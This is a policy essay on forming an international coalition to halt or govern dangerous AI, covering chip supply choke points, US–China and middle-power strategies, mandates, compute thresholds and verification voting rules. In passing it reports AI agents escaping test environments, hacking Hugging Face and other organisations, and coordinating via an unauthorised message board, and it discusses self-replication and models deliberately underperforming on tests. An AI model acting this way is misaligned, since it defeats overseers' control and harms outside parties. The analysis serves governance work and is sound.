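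| Manufacture and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Within months |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Over years, unless ASML also stopped servicing installed machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (two), United States | Within months |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | At once, for developers who rent |

Memory is the tightest step at present. All three makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

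China's experience shows how much a choke point can limit chip production. After the United States restricted sales of this memory to China, Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, had to rely on stockpiles, smuggling and a small domestic supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

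But China's small share of compute is still a large amount. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is more than xAI's entire stock at the end of 2025, and xAI trains frontier models. China is therefore still one of the states that could build dangerous AI.

The gap also depends on American export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

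The states that meet the removal test are the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Japan nearly makes the list because it produces chip-making equipment. Including Taiwan is awkward because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It might take part as it does in the World Trade Organization, where it is a member alongside China as a "separate customs territory".

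Malaysia is a less essential member. A coalition could survive without it, but controls on AI hardware would be easier to evade. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling.

### Starting with the United States and China

The quickest way to form a coalition is to start with the United States and China, because either could wreck any agreement by staying out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Its technical governance team has drafted a treaty to halt development, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which the two countries would lead.

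MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this arrangement to a wartime alliance. Athens and Sparta put aside their rivalry to fight Persia, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally as soon as Germany invaded it. MIRI uses these cases to explain why rivals might make large sacrifices together. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40 per cent of US output, and MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost far less.

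MIRI finds it plausible that one government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise describe the contest as a trust dilemma, similar to the stag hunt discussed earlier, in which each side would hold back if it could rely on the other to do so. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI.

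The wartime comparison has serious weaknesses. In most of MIRI's cases, the enemy had already attacked somebody before the rivals joined forces. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and joined Britain only after the Germans invaded Soviet territory in 1941, so even a threat as plain as Hitler did not unite the rivals in advance. MIRI also lists only rivals who did combine, which is little evidence of how often a common danger fails to unite them. Finally, both governments hope to own the most powerful AI, whereas nobody in those wars hoped to own the enemy.

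MIRI concedes that a critic could call the threat unclear or not really external, and replies that it will become clearer with time. That is probably right, but the evidence could be a disaster, or a system so close to completion that its owner would rather finish it than stop.

The United States and China have so far done little together on AI safety. They held formal talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, with few tangible results, and Franklin (2026) found no formal follow-up as of February 2026. AI came up again at the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

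If the two agreed, they would not need everyone else to join. In a companion post, MIRI argues that a group with control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could contain non-members. Members would gather their own chips into monitored sites, which would also stop outsiders from renting them undetected. They would refuse to sell outsiders chips or chipmaking machines, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere, so that a laboratory could not escape the ban by moving abroad. States that joined would get access to the coalition's compute for approved uses.

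MIRI expects small states to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, which is a greater burden for a small economy, and wants the founders to pay most of it in the early years. It also thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The figures above make this last claim convincing, but only if China is a member.

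### Starting with the middle powers

One proposal is a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence. It does not depend on the United States or China cooperating at the start. The rationale is that a state that can neither compete in the AI race nor persuade the leaders to stop may have to ally itself with one of them and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. Even then, it would face extinction if the winner lost control of its AI.

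Signatories would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. Each time an outsider's research crossed another red line, members would escalate, from tighter export controls to sanctions and finally to complete economic isolation. They would act together so that no member faced retaliation alone. As the membership grew, each superpower would see that it could isolate the other by joining, and the two might switch from racing to cooperating.

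Under a minimum-participation clause of the kind discussed earlier, the agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its people. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of the population. To meet the population threshold, they would need India, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The clause also doesn't require the countries that control choke points in the chip supply chain to join, so the agreement could take effect without South Korea, Taiwan or the Netherlands.

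Choke points supply much of the leverage. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, relays a list that Judith Dada drew up in the *Economist*: ASML in the Netherlands, memory in South Korea, chip-making equipment in Japan, energy in Canada and Norway, industrial data in Germany, and talent and security expertise in Britain. Each is fragile alone and stronger when pooled. Dada's aim, however, was the more modest one of bargaining for access to American AI. A government might well risk a quarrel with Washington for better access but refuse to risk one for a halt.

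The levers also work at different speeds. Withholding ASML's machines would do little for years, and the US government has a say in where they go because they contain American components. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, calls such controls a "desperation move" that might not serve Dutch or European economic interests. South Korea and Taiwan hold the levers that would take effect within months, but both rely on the United States for their defence.

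The United States could exploit that dependence by pressing members one at a time until one left. Supporters of the agreement accept this and suggest very heavy penalties for defectors, but they admit that the plan ultimately needs governments that are deeply convinced of the danger. Penalties alone look inadequate, because it is hard to think of anything Canada or Germany could threaten that would worry South Korea more than losing American protection.

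Other proposals would have middle powers work with Washington. Brookings, an American think tank, suggests that they commit to buying one another's technology. They would do this within US-led initiatives where interests align, and alongside those initiatives where middle powers need their own capacity. Forethought, a research organisation, goes further, arguing that the United States needs the help of the democratic middle powers to beat China, so they should provide it and ask for something in return.

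Middle powers may find market access easier to use as leverage, since it doesn't require them to control a choke point. Franklin proposes that they set mandatory rules, such as requirements to report AI incidents, for every model offered on their territory. A company that wants European customers would have to comply regardless of its own government's position. This could improve transparency fairly soon, but it would not stop a company or a military from training a dangerous model and keeping it within its own country.

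### A European start with an open door

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) gives the founding role to Europe. France, Britain and other willing states would start a coalition open to all, perhaps with only Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg at first. They would then try to recruit countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, and eventually both superpowers. In the finished coalition, members would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure sites under a common organisation, and a large minority of members, for example 30 per cent, could switch it off.

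European states are on better terms with the United States and China than those two are with each other, and they have more reason than either to fear anyone winning the AI race. Franklin adds that the quarrel over Greenland has made Europe more credible to China, which previously had good reason to treat Europeans as an extension of American power. Franklin sees an opening for joint work on incident response and early-warning signs, and hopes that a later US administration might accept rules that everyone else had already adopted.

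The off-switch would give small states a reason to join, because in a coalition of twenty, any six members could halt a project they feared. But it would be very hard to persuade the United States to accept it, because six foreign governments could then shut down most of the world's AI compute.

A pool of European chips would leave out nearly all frontier AI development, because Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States. Supporters cite the European Coal and Steel Community as evidence that states can pool a strategic industry quickly. France proposed it in May 1950 and its institutions were working by August 1952, but its six founders owned the coal and steel they pooled.

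MSADS relies partly on pressure. European governments would announce in advance which kinds of AI development they would regard as a threat to their security, and how their response might escalate, starting with market restrictions. Americans might see this as a threat from allies and become less willing to cooperate. The counterargument is that the warning would name no country, would come with an offer of membership, and would be safer to give early than in a crisis. The strategy's originator is still unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. A coalition could offer membership without the warnings, but it would then have little leverage to persuade a superpower to join.

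### Building a model of their own

Middle powers could also try to become developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers" pool their compute, researchers and data. These are countries with substantial talent and resources but too little scale to reach the frontier alone. Without pooling these, the paper argues, they must choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind without it.

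On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave European organisations access to its Claude Mythos 5 model so that they could find flaws in their own software, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. The department lifted the order on 1 July.

The project would be expensive, but not absurdly so. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster of chips will cost about $20.6 billion. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those chips are as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, the five sites will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

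The blueprint's more hopeful argument is about talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though this count includes emigrants who may not want to return. But Chatham House, a British think tank, finds middle powers severely constrained on nearly every critical input. The partnership would still buy most of its chips from American companies, so Washington could cut it off at that earlier step.

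In the earlier example of ten developers, adding an eleventh who is just as careless as the rest raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 40.1 to 43.1 per cent. Adding one who is ten times as careful still raises it, to 40.4 per cent. A new developer reduces the total risk only if it changes what the others do.

A public project could share its safety research, let in inspectors and show that a careful developer can keep up. It could also give its members a stronger voice in negotiations over AI. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so push companies to improve their practices. But the blueprint's main motive is sovereignty, and a government that joins to stop depending on others will not readily agree to stop training when the model starts to look useful. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who both contributed to the blueprint,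 admit that such a partnership would not prioritise safety by default.

The partnership could also make the coalition's monitoring harder. Europe has no single site with enough power for the largest training runs, so the partnership would rely on distributed training, which spreads one run over data centres in several countries. The newer techniques have yet to work at the scale of the largest models. If the partnership got them to work, others could use them to spread a forbidden run over sites too small to attract attention.

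On balance, the project looks like another competitor in the AI race unless its founders set limits on it from the start, for example by accepting outside inspection and a capability threshold at which it must stop. They would find it easier to agree on such terms before anyone had spent $20 billion.

### Whether leaving China out hardens the blocs

A coalition of American allies would be much easier to form than one that included China. Its members already share intelligence, and they control every choke point in the table. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute and is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, by Epoch AI's estimate. From this point of view, including China would cause trouble without giving the coalition much more power.

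The objection to exclusion is that it creates a rival. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how competing technical standards and the treatment of supply chains as security matters are already deepening the split between the two camps. Franklin thinks China would be very unlikely to give up if the United States reached superintelligence first. A hurried attempt to catch up would be among the most dangerous ways to build such a system.

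Excluding China would also weaken MIRI's plan for containing outsiders. China is trying to reproduce every step of the chip supply chain, and Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute within China. If excluded, China could eventually sell chips to every other state the coalition had cut off. For now it has few chips to spare, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The case for leaving China out is therefore reasonably good if the coalition wants a few years' delay, but poor if it wants a lasting halt.

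In the earlier model of twenty states, a penalty drew outsiders in because joining removed it. American chip controls do not give China that incentive, because no safety measure it could adopt would lift them. Franklin points out that the Trump administration did not try to link sales of H200 chips to safety standards when it eased the controls on them. A founding group without China could do better by publishing the terms on which China could join and making access to chips depend on meeting them, though Beijing might still refuse.

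### Whether restraint lets others catch up

The careful members of any coalition worry that if they slow down and others do not, the most reckless developer may take the lead. MIRI accepts that if the leading country halts alone, the country in second place will probably catch up and continue development.

If the United States froze its stock of AI compute at 72 per cent of today's world total while China's, at 10 per cent, doubled every nine months, China would catch up in roughly two years. Export controls currently keep China's stock from growing anywhere near that fast, so the United States could hold back and keep its lead only if it continued to deny China chips.

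Denying chips to states outside the coalition works less well as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which is within the range of common estimates. A state with a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous system needs today would then have enough in a little over four years without buying another chip. MIRI agrees that progress outside the coalition could cancel its advantage, but thinks this would take a compute-poor state many years. MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as hardware, which should slow the fall in compute requirements because members would stop making and publishing most of the discoveries. But limits on research are much harder to enforce than limits on chips, and a few researchers who moved to a non-member state could take a lot of knowledge with them.

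Another drawback of a long pause is that everyone below the limit can keep improving until they reach it. A coalition that began by watching two or three developers could end up watching dozens, each a short step from the forbidden level. This would recreate the problem of trust among twenty capable states, and sooner if the coalition does nothing about chips.

Restraint can still be worthwhile, but a group that controls the supply chain is better placed to make it work than one that only promises to be careful. The five states on the short list would have few rivals to fear for several years if they paused together, whereas a pause by Europe alone would hardly affect the race.

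### Members, advisers or regulated parties

A coalition that didn't work closely with companies would learn of incidents late, because companies are usually the first to know when something goes wrong. They also own most of the chips and employ most of the experts. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then re-examined its own tests and found three cases in which its models had hacked into outside organisations. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey base their account of these incidents partly on the companies' own disclosures.

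Making companies full members would bring in that knowledge, and companies can often commit themselves faster than parliaments can. The argument for giving Google a seat is that it owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, far more than all of China's companies together. But a company cannot keep a promise that its government forbids. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreigners, European bodies lost the access that Anthropic had granted them. An American company's membership would add little if the United States were already a member, and if it were not, the US government could stop the company from keeping its commitments.

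Companies also have an interest in the vote, since a developer with a say over the capability threshold would help set the limit on its own next product. MIRI expects firms in coalition countries to lobby against rules that let foreign competitors undercut them, and firms elsewhere to lobby against their countries joining because they stand to profit from pushing closer to the limit.

MIRI's draft treats companies as regulated parties. States make the commitments and extend them through national law to people and firms, including those that move abroad. This seems right for any measure that involves stopping a project. The regulation should also cover more of the supply chain than most discussion of "AI companies" suggests. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers don't train frontier models, but they could do more than most governments to prevent one from being trained.

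Regulators will need advice from the laboratories' engineers on what test results mean. Voluntary arrangements can also serve as a stopgap until states agree. According to Chatham House, Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. But developers can decline such a request, and they have more reason to do so if they have problems to hide.

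## What the coalition should be charged with doing

The more a coalition demands, the more states will decline to join it, as Nordhaus's climate club showed. A coalition for AI safety therefore has to choose between asking a little of many states and asking a lot of a few. The table lists eight possible mandates, roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Mandate | What members give up | What it could prevent | What others must be able to check |
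|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Some experts' time | Disputes over basic facts | Very little |
| Common tests | Some secrecy about unreleased models | Release of a model with dangers that tests can find | That the tested model is the one in use |
| Incident reporting | Secrecy about failures | Repeats of a known accident | That members report their accidents |
| Emergency planning | Freedom to improvise alone | Confusion and delay in a crisis | That shutdown procedures work, which drills can show |
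| Certification of national regulators | Freedom to regulate as they like | Developers moving to lax countries | That each regulator enforces its rules |
| Bans on named behaviours or uses | The banned applications, some of them military | The dangers on the list | What models can do and how governments use them |
| Limits on training | Stronger models | Dangers that nobody has listed | How every large data centre uses its chips |
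| Joint control of development | National frontier projects | Races between members | That nobody has a secret project |

The order is only rough, because a ban costs little if it covers something that nobody much wants to do. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

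### Reports, tests and warnings

A shared scientific assessment that rival governments trusted could narrow the gap in their beliefs that keeps both of them racing, though it would not prevent accidents by itself. Some of this work already exists. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an international report on advanced AI in May 2024. The United Nations now has a scientific panel too. In September 2026, the panel described how the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

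Common tests require more, since testers need access to the models. They can run simple tests by using a model as any customer would, but a serious test may require them to examine the weights or retrain the model, which a government will rarely let foreigners do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* therefore expects each country's AI safety institute (a government body that tests models) to examine the models built at home, and the other institutes to accept its results. This requires them to place a lot of trust in an institute whose government may want the model released.

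The results are also hard to interpret. The same review describes Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. Righetti would rather design tests whose results nobody could dispute, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model than without it. Such a trial would be slow, which is a drawback if the coalition has only months.

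The two leading powers have made the most diplomatic progress on incident reporting. After talks in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Their officials had also discussed early warnings of threats. The channel will work only if both sides mean the same thing by "incident", and neither can easily tell when the other fails to report one. Accidents that cross borders are easier to detect. In the same week as the talks, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. An accident that stays inside one laboratory may be just as informative, but only the laboratory's staff would know of it.

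### Emergency plans and the Venice statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Venice in September 2024, they agreed on a *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which asks states for three things.

The first is emergency preparedness. National safety authorities would meet in a new international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, drawing up contingency plans and setting tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response). The body would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of these measures. Later it could set verification standards, and members could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

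The scientists also want a Safety Assurance Framework, under which developers must show their own national authority that a system will not cross agreed red lines. Early-warning thresholds would mark the level of ability at which a model might come close to crossing one. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. A state could require independent experts to approve the case before training continued. Monitoring would continue after release, because systems that interact with each other may behave in ways that testers did not anticipate.

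The third request is for money for independent research on safety and verification. The version of the statement Gardels published in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets the target at a third of all AI research and development.

The extent of agreement between Chinese and Western scientists is striking, but they were speaking for themselves. Their framework also leaves the hardest judgement to national authorities, so each developer would have to convince its own country's regulator. IDAIS treats this as a beginning and says that, in the longer term, states should prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

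### Certifying the regulators

The coalition could check on national authorities by inspecting them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an International AI Organization that would certify whether a state's regulation meets international standards. To keep its certificate, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Non-party measures of this kind made the twenty-state coalition grow.

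The scheme is less intrusive than it sounds, because inspectors would mostly look at a regulator's rules, staff and enforcement record, and would not need to inspect the models. That also means they could miss a lot. A competent regulator might pass every inspection and still be lenient with the one national company that matters, or have no authority over a military project.

### Red lines and their deadline

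In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that nobody may do with AI, and to have strong enforcement in place by then.

The campaign offers examples of prohibitions but endorses no particular list. Some would ban uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, killing people without meaningful human control, or mass surveillance. Others would ban certain kinds of systems, such as those that copy themselves without permission, help build weapons of mass destruction, or cannot be shut down. A treaty would set the prohibitions, national regulators would license and audit developers, and an international technical body would verify compliance.

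Bans on model behaviour are easier to verify than bans on use. Inspectors can test whether a model can copy itself. They would have to watch a government to find out whether it uses a model for surveillance, and few governments would allow that.

The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments are nowhere near meeting it. The campaign planned for states to endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, refine them at a UN meeting in July, and finish the year with a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement. That last step would only have opened treaty negotiations, so the plan would have fallen short of the call's demand even if everything had gone well. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking governments to agree on red lines, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres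 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that in late November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a framework for managing AI risks within a year. His deadline is about eleven months after the one for red lines.

Governments have missed this sort of target before. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 of them and the EU promised to work out shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Governments can easily promise to agree on a limit when nobody has proposed a number.

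### Limits on training

A limit on training covers dangers that a list of forbidden behaviours would miss because nobody thought of them, but it also stops models that would have been harmless. Most proposals set the limit in training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, because it is easier to find and count chips than to measure a model's abilities.

The proposed figures differ by a factor of 100,000. The last column of the table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips could do that much work in a month, if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (about 40 per cent of its peak rate).

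| Where regulation would start | Source of the figure | H100 chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ operations | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and others | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's executive order, since revoked | 100,000 |

Under the lowest figure, anyone who ran one good chip for a month would count as a regulated developer. OpenAI's entire stock of chips at the end of 2025 could have reached the highest figure in less than two days.

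*International Agreements on AI Safety*, which collects these figures, also proposes a treaty of its own that uses compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would bring scrutiny, and what the scrutiny found would decide whether the developer had to stop. For this reason its drafters, Scholefield, Martin and Barten, call it a conditional treaty. It would work as follows:

- The network of national AI safety institutes sets the compute threshold and revises it.
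- Public testers with deep access to the model examine it at intervals during training. Accredited private firms may audit the developer's security and management.
- The institutes must be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse.
- If they find the risk unacceptable, the member states make sure that development pauses.

The institutes decide, and governments carry out the decision. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its drafters think it needs both the United States and China. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use, and inspectors could visit data centres. Members would give up the right to finish a model they have already paid for, but only if the model looks dangerous. That is a lot to ask, but the condition should make the treaty easier to sign than a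 flat ban.

The proposal has no rule for what happens when the institutes disagree, and it relies on tests that its drafters call immature. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so a literal reading of "convinced" might require institutes to stop every frontier model, while a loose one would lead them to stop none.

### Joint control of development

Some proposals would take the most dangerous work away from individual countries. Tolga Bilge would allow models trained with more than 10²³ operations only in a joint laboratory, and would ban any trained with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. That ban would rule out today's frontier models, since OpenAI's chips could have performed that many operations in about ten hours.

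*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) defines the levels by risk instead. AI with negligible global risk would need no common rules. Developers of AI with manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards. Models with a higher but still tolerable risk could exist only in an international laboratory, and anything riskier would be forbidden until adequate safeguards existed. A political council would set the thresholds, a scientific commission would assess the risks, an agency would monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

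Tiers based on risk let the same institutions cope with very different futures. If safety research goes well, almost all models fall into the lower tiers, and if AI abilities advance faster than safety research, even the joint laboratory holds back. But nobody yet knows how to measure the risk, so the council would spend much of its time arguing about which tier a model belongs in.

A joint laboratory would remove the pressure to cut corners, provided it had no rivals. The pooled project that Abecassis and colleagues propose would instead add a competitor. A joint laboratory would also need stricter verification than any other mandate, because a state that cheated would be racing against a single, deliberately cautious laboratory. International ownership does not make a model aligned, so Scholefield and colleagues seem right to give such a laboratory no exemption from their treaty's tests.

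### One duty, written out

Much of a mandate's strength depends on details that rarely reach a summit declaration. Suppose a coalition wants to stop models that can copy themselves out of their developer's control. An invented clause might read:

1. Developers register every training run that will exceed 10²⁵ operations, counting all later training of the same model. A technical panel resets the figure every three months.
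2. When a run reaches that figure, and each time its total then doubles, the panel's testers give the model 60 attempts to copy itself to a computer it has no permission to use and keep running there for an hour.
3. If any attempt succeeds, the developer stops training the model within 24 hours and stops using it, inside the company as well as outside.
4. Five national institutes, none from the developer's own country, review the case within 14 days. The stop continues until three of them vote to lift it.
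5. If the developer does not comply, its home government cuts off the computing power.

Tests can miss a capability if they give the model too few attempts. A model that succeeds one time in twenty has more than a one-in-three chance of failing 20 attempts in a row. With 60 attempts, the chance that it fails them all falls to under 5 per cent. Even then, the test fails if the model recognises it and deliberately underperforms.

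Vague wording would make the clause easy to evade. One of the campaign's example red lines would prohibit systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A developer whose model writes most of the code for its successor could say that the improvement was not significant, or that the successor is a different system. A manager could sign one authorisation to cover a whole year. But a precise clause covers fewer cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have breached the invented clause unless they had also copied themselves, so the coalition would need several such clauses and a quick way to add more.

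An outdated compute threshold would do the damage less visibly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. Its developer would not have to register it, and nobody would test it. Miotti and Wasil suggest an annual meeting in Geneva to review their threshold, but by the end of each year it would be three times too high. With a quarterly review, it would be about a third too high at worst. The clause must also define which compute counts. Experts disagree on whether to include the compute spent on improving a model after its main training. If the threshold excluded it, a developer could stay under the limit by moving more of the work to that stage.

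The third way to fail is to leave out item 4. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with critical abilities until its safeguards meet a critical standard, but OpenAI decides when they do. Among states, a clause that named no judge would lead to a dispute between the developer's government and everyone else, and training would likely continue in the meantime.

The coalition needs a voting rule as well as named judges. Suppose each of the five institutes independently has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 20 per cent chance of judging a safe one dangerous.

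| Votes needed to keep the model stopped | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 67% |
| Three | 84% | 6% |
| All five | 17% | 0.03% |

Requiring unanimity to keep a model stopped would let five out of six dangerous models go ahead, although diplomats like unanimity because it protects every member from being outvoted. Letting a single institute keep a model stopped would catch nearly all the dangerous models but also block two-thirds of the safe ones. No government with a large AI industry would tolerate that for long. A majority looks like the best compromise on these numbers. Real institutes would do worse than those in the table if they all relied on the same tests, because they would make the same mistakes.

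### Catastrophe only, or everything

A coalition could address only catastrophic risk, or it could also address access to AI, economic development and human rights. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a broad framework convention that would set out common aims, and separate protocols that would contain the duties, as in the ozone agreements. They list nine possible protocols, including ones on benefit-sharing, military AI and manipulation. They would negotiate the public safety protocol early, because the harm could be enormous and could come within a few years, and because every state has an interest in avoiding it. A core group could adopt that protocol before the rest of the world did.

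The risk is that states sign the framework but never finish the protocol that matters. Villalobos and Maas, who also favour a framework convention, would reduce this risk by listing the protocols in the original treaty with a timetable for each.

The United States seems willing to discuss a specific AI danger with a rival, but not much else about AI with all countries. On 23 September 2026, its representative told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Two days later, the White House announced the incident channel with China.

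Adding rights to the mandate could make this worse. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have endorsed a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, but a binding and verified version would be harder for Beijing to accept. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, which suggests that Washington might resist a treaty with the same limits. These causes are serious, but they have other forums, and a coalition that made them conditions of membership could lose China and the United States, the two members it needs most.

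Most other states care at least as much about getting AI as about restraining it. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants called for keeping frontier models under human control. Xinhua reported that they also proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. This is the usual bargain, in which states without frontier AI accept limits on it and help enforce them in return for a share of the benefits.

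A modest allocation of chips would not persuade any of the five states on the short list of essential members to join. It might persuade Malaysia and other countries that could host data centres or serve as smuggling routes. Benefit-sharing is therefore a good way to prevent evasion once the core members have joined, but a poor way to recruit them.

The form of the benefit matters too. A regional pool of 1,000 H100s is harmless today, but in four years, at the rate of progress assumed above, those chips could do what 81,000 can do now, which is the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Access to models that run in members' data centres would be safer, and members could withdraw it from a state that broke the rules. But many governments want to escape that dependence. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI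 on its own terms. A pool whose chips are registered and open to inspection might satisfy both sides.

Money raises fewer safety problems. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away all profits above some very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that such promises are easier to obtain before anyone has made the profits. They are probably right, but the promise would fall due only when a company had become rich enough to resist paying. A poor country deciding whether to join would be sensible to value the promise well below its face value and to ask for something sooner.

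### Research that rivals can share

A coalition that includes rivals will need them to do some research together, whatever its mandate. Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or let a hostile partner plant something harmful. The first has already happened in ordinary research, where training models on human feedback began partly as a safety technique but also made them perform better.

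By these criteria, verification methods are among the safest things to work on, because confirming how much compute a training run used doesn't reveal how to build a better model. The danger is that inspectors may see other sensitive details, such as the layout and security of a data centre. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. AI inspectors could likewise carry instruments that check only one agreed fact. Sabotage is harder to deal with, because a partner might build a hidden flaw into the verification tools that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

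Shared protocols are also fairly safe, since they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Rivals could agree on what counts as an incident, what a developer's safety plan should contain, or how well a company should guard its model weights, without revealing their own methods. But states tend to push for standards that favour their own companies, so negotiations may be slow and bad-tempered.

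Shared computing infrastructure is riskier, because chips provided for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Tests for dangerous abilities are difficult to share because the questions themselves can be dangerous. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains a fair amount of information about making one, and a test of cyberattacks on a power grid may reveal where the grid is weak. Rivals could still agree on how to run such tests and report the scores while keeping their own questions secret.

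Technological leaders have given safety technology away before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons, and Americans were safer if Soviet bombs had them. If somebody invents a technique that reliably stops AI models from copying themselves, it might be shared in the same way, provided it can be explained without revealing how the models work.

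## How founding groups formed around nuclear and other weapons technology

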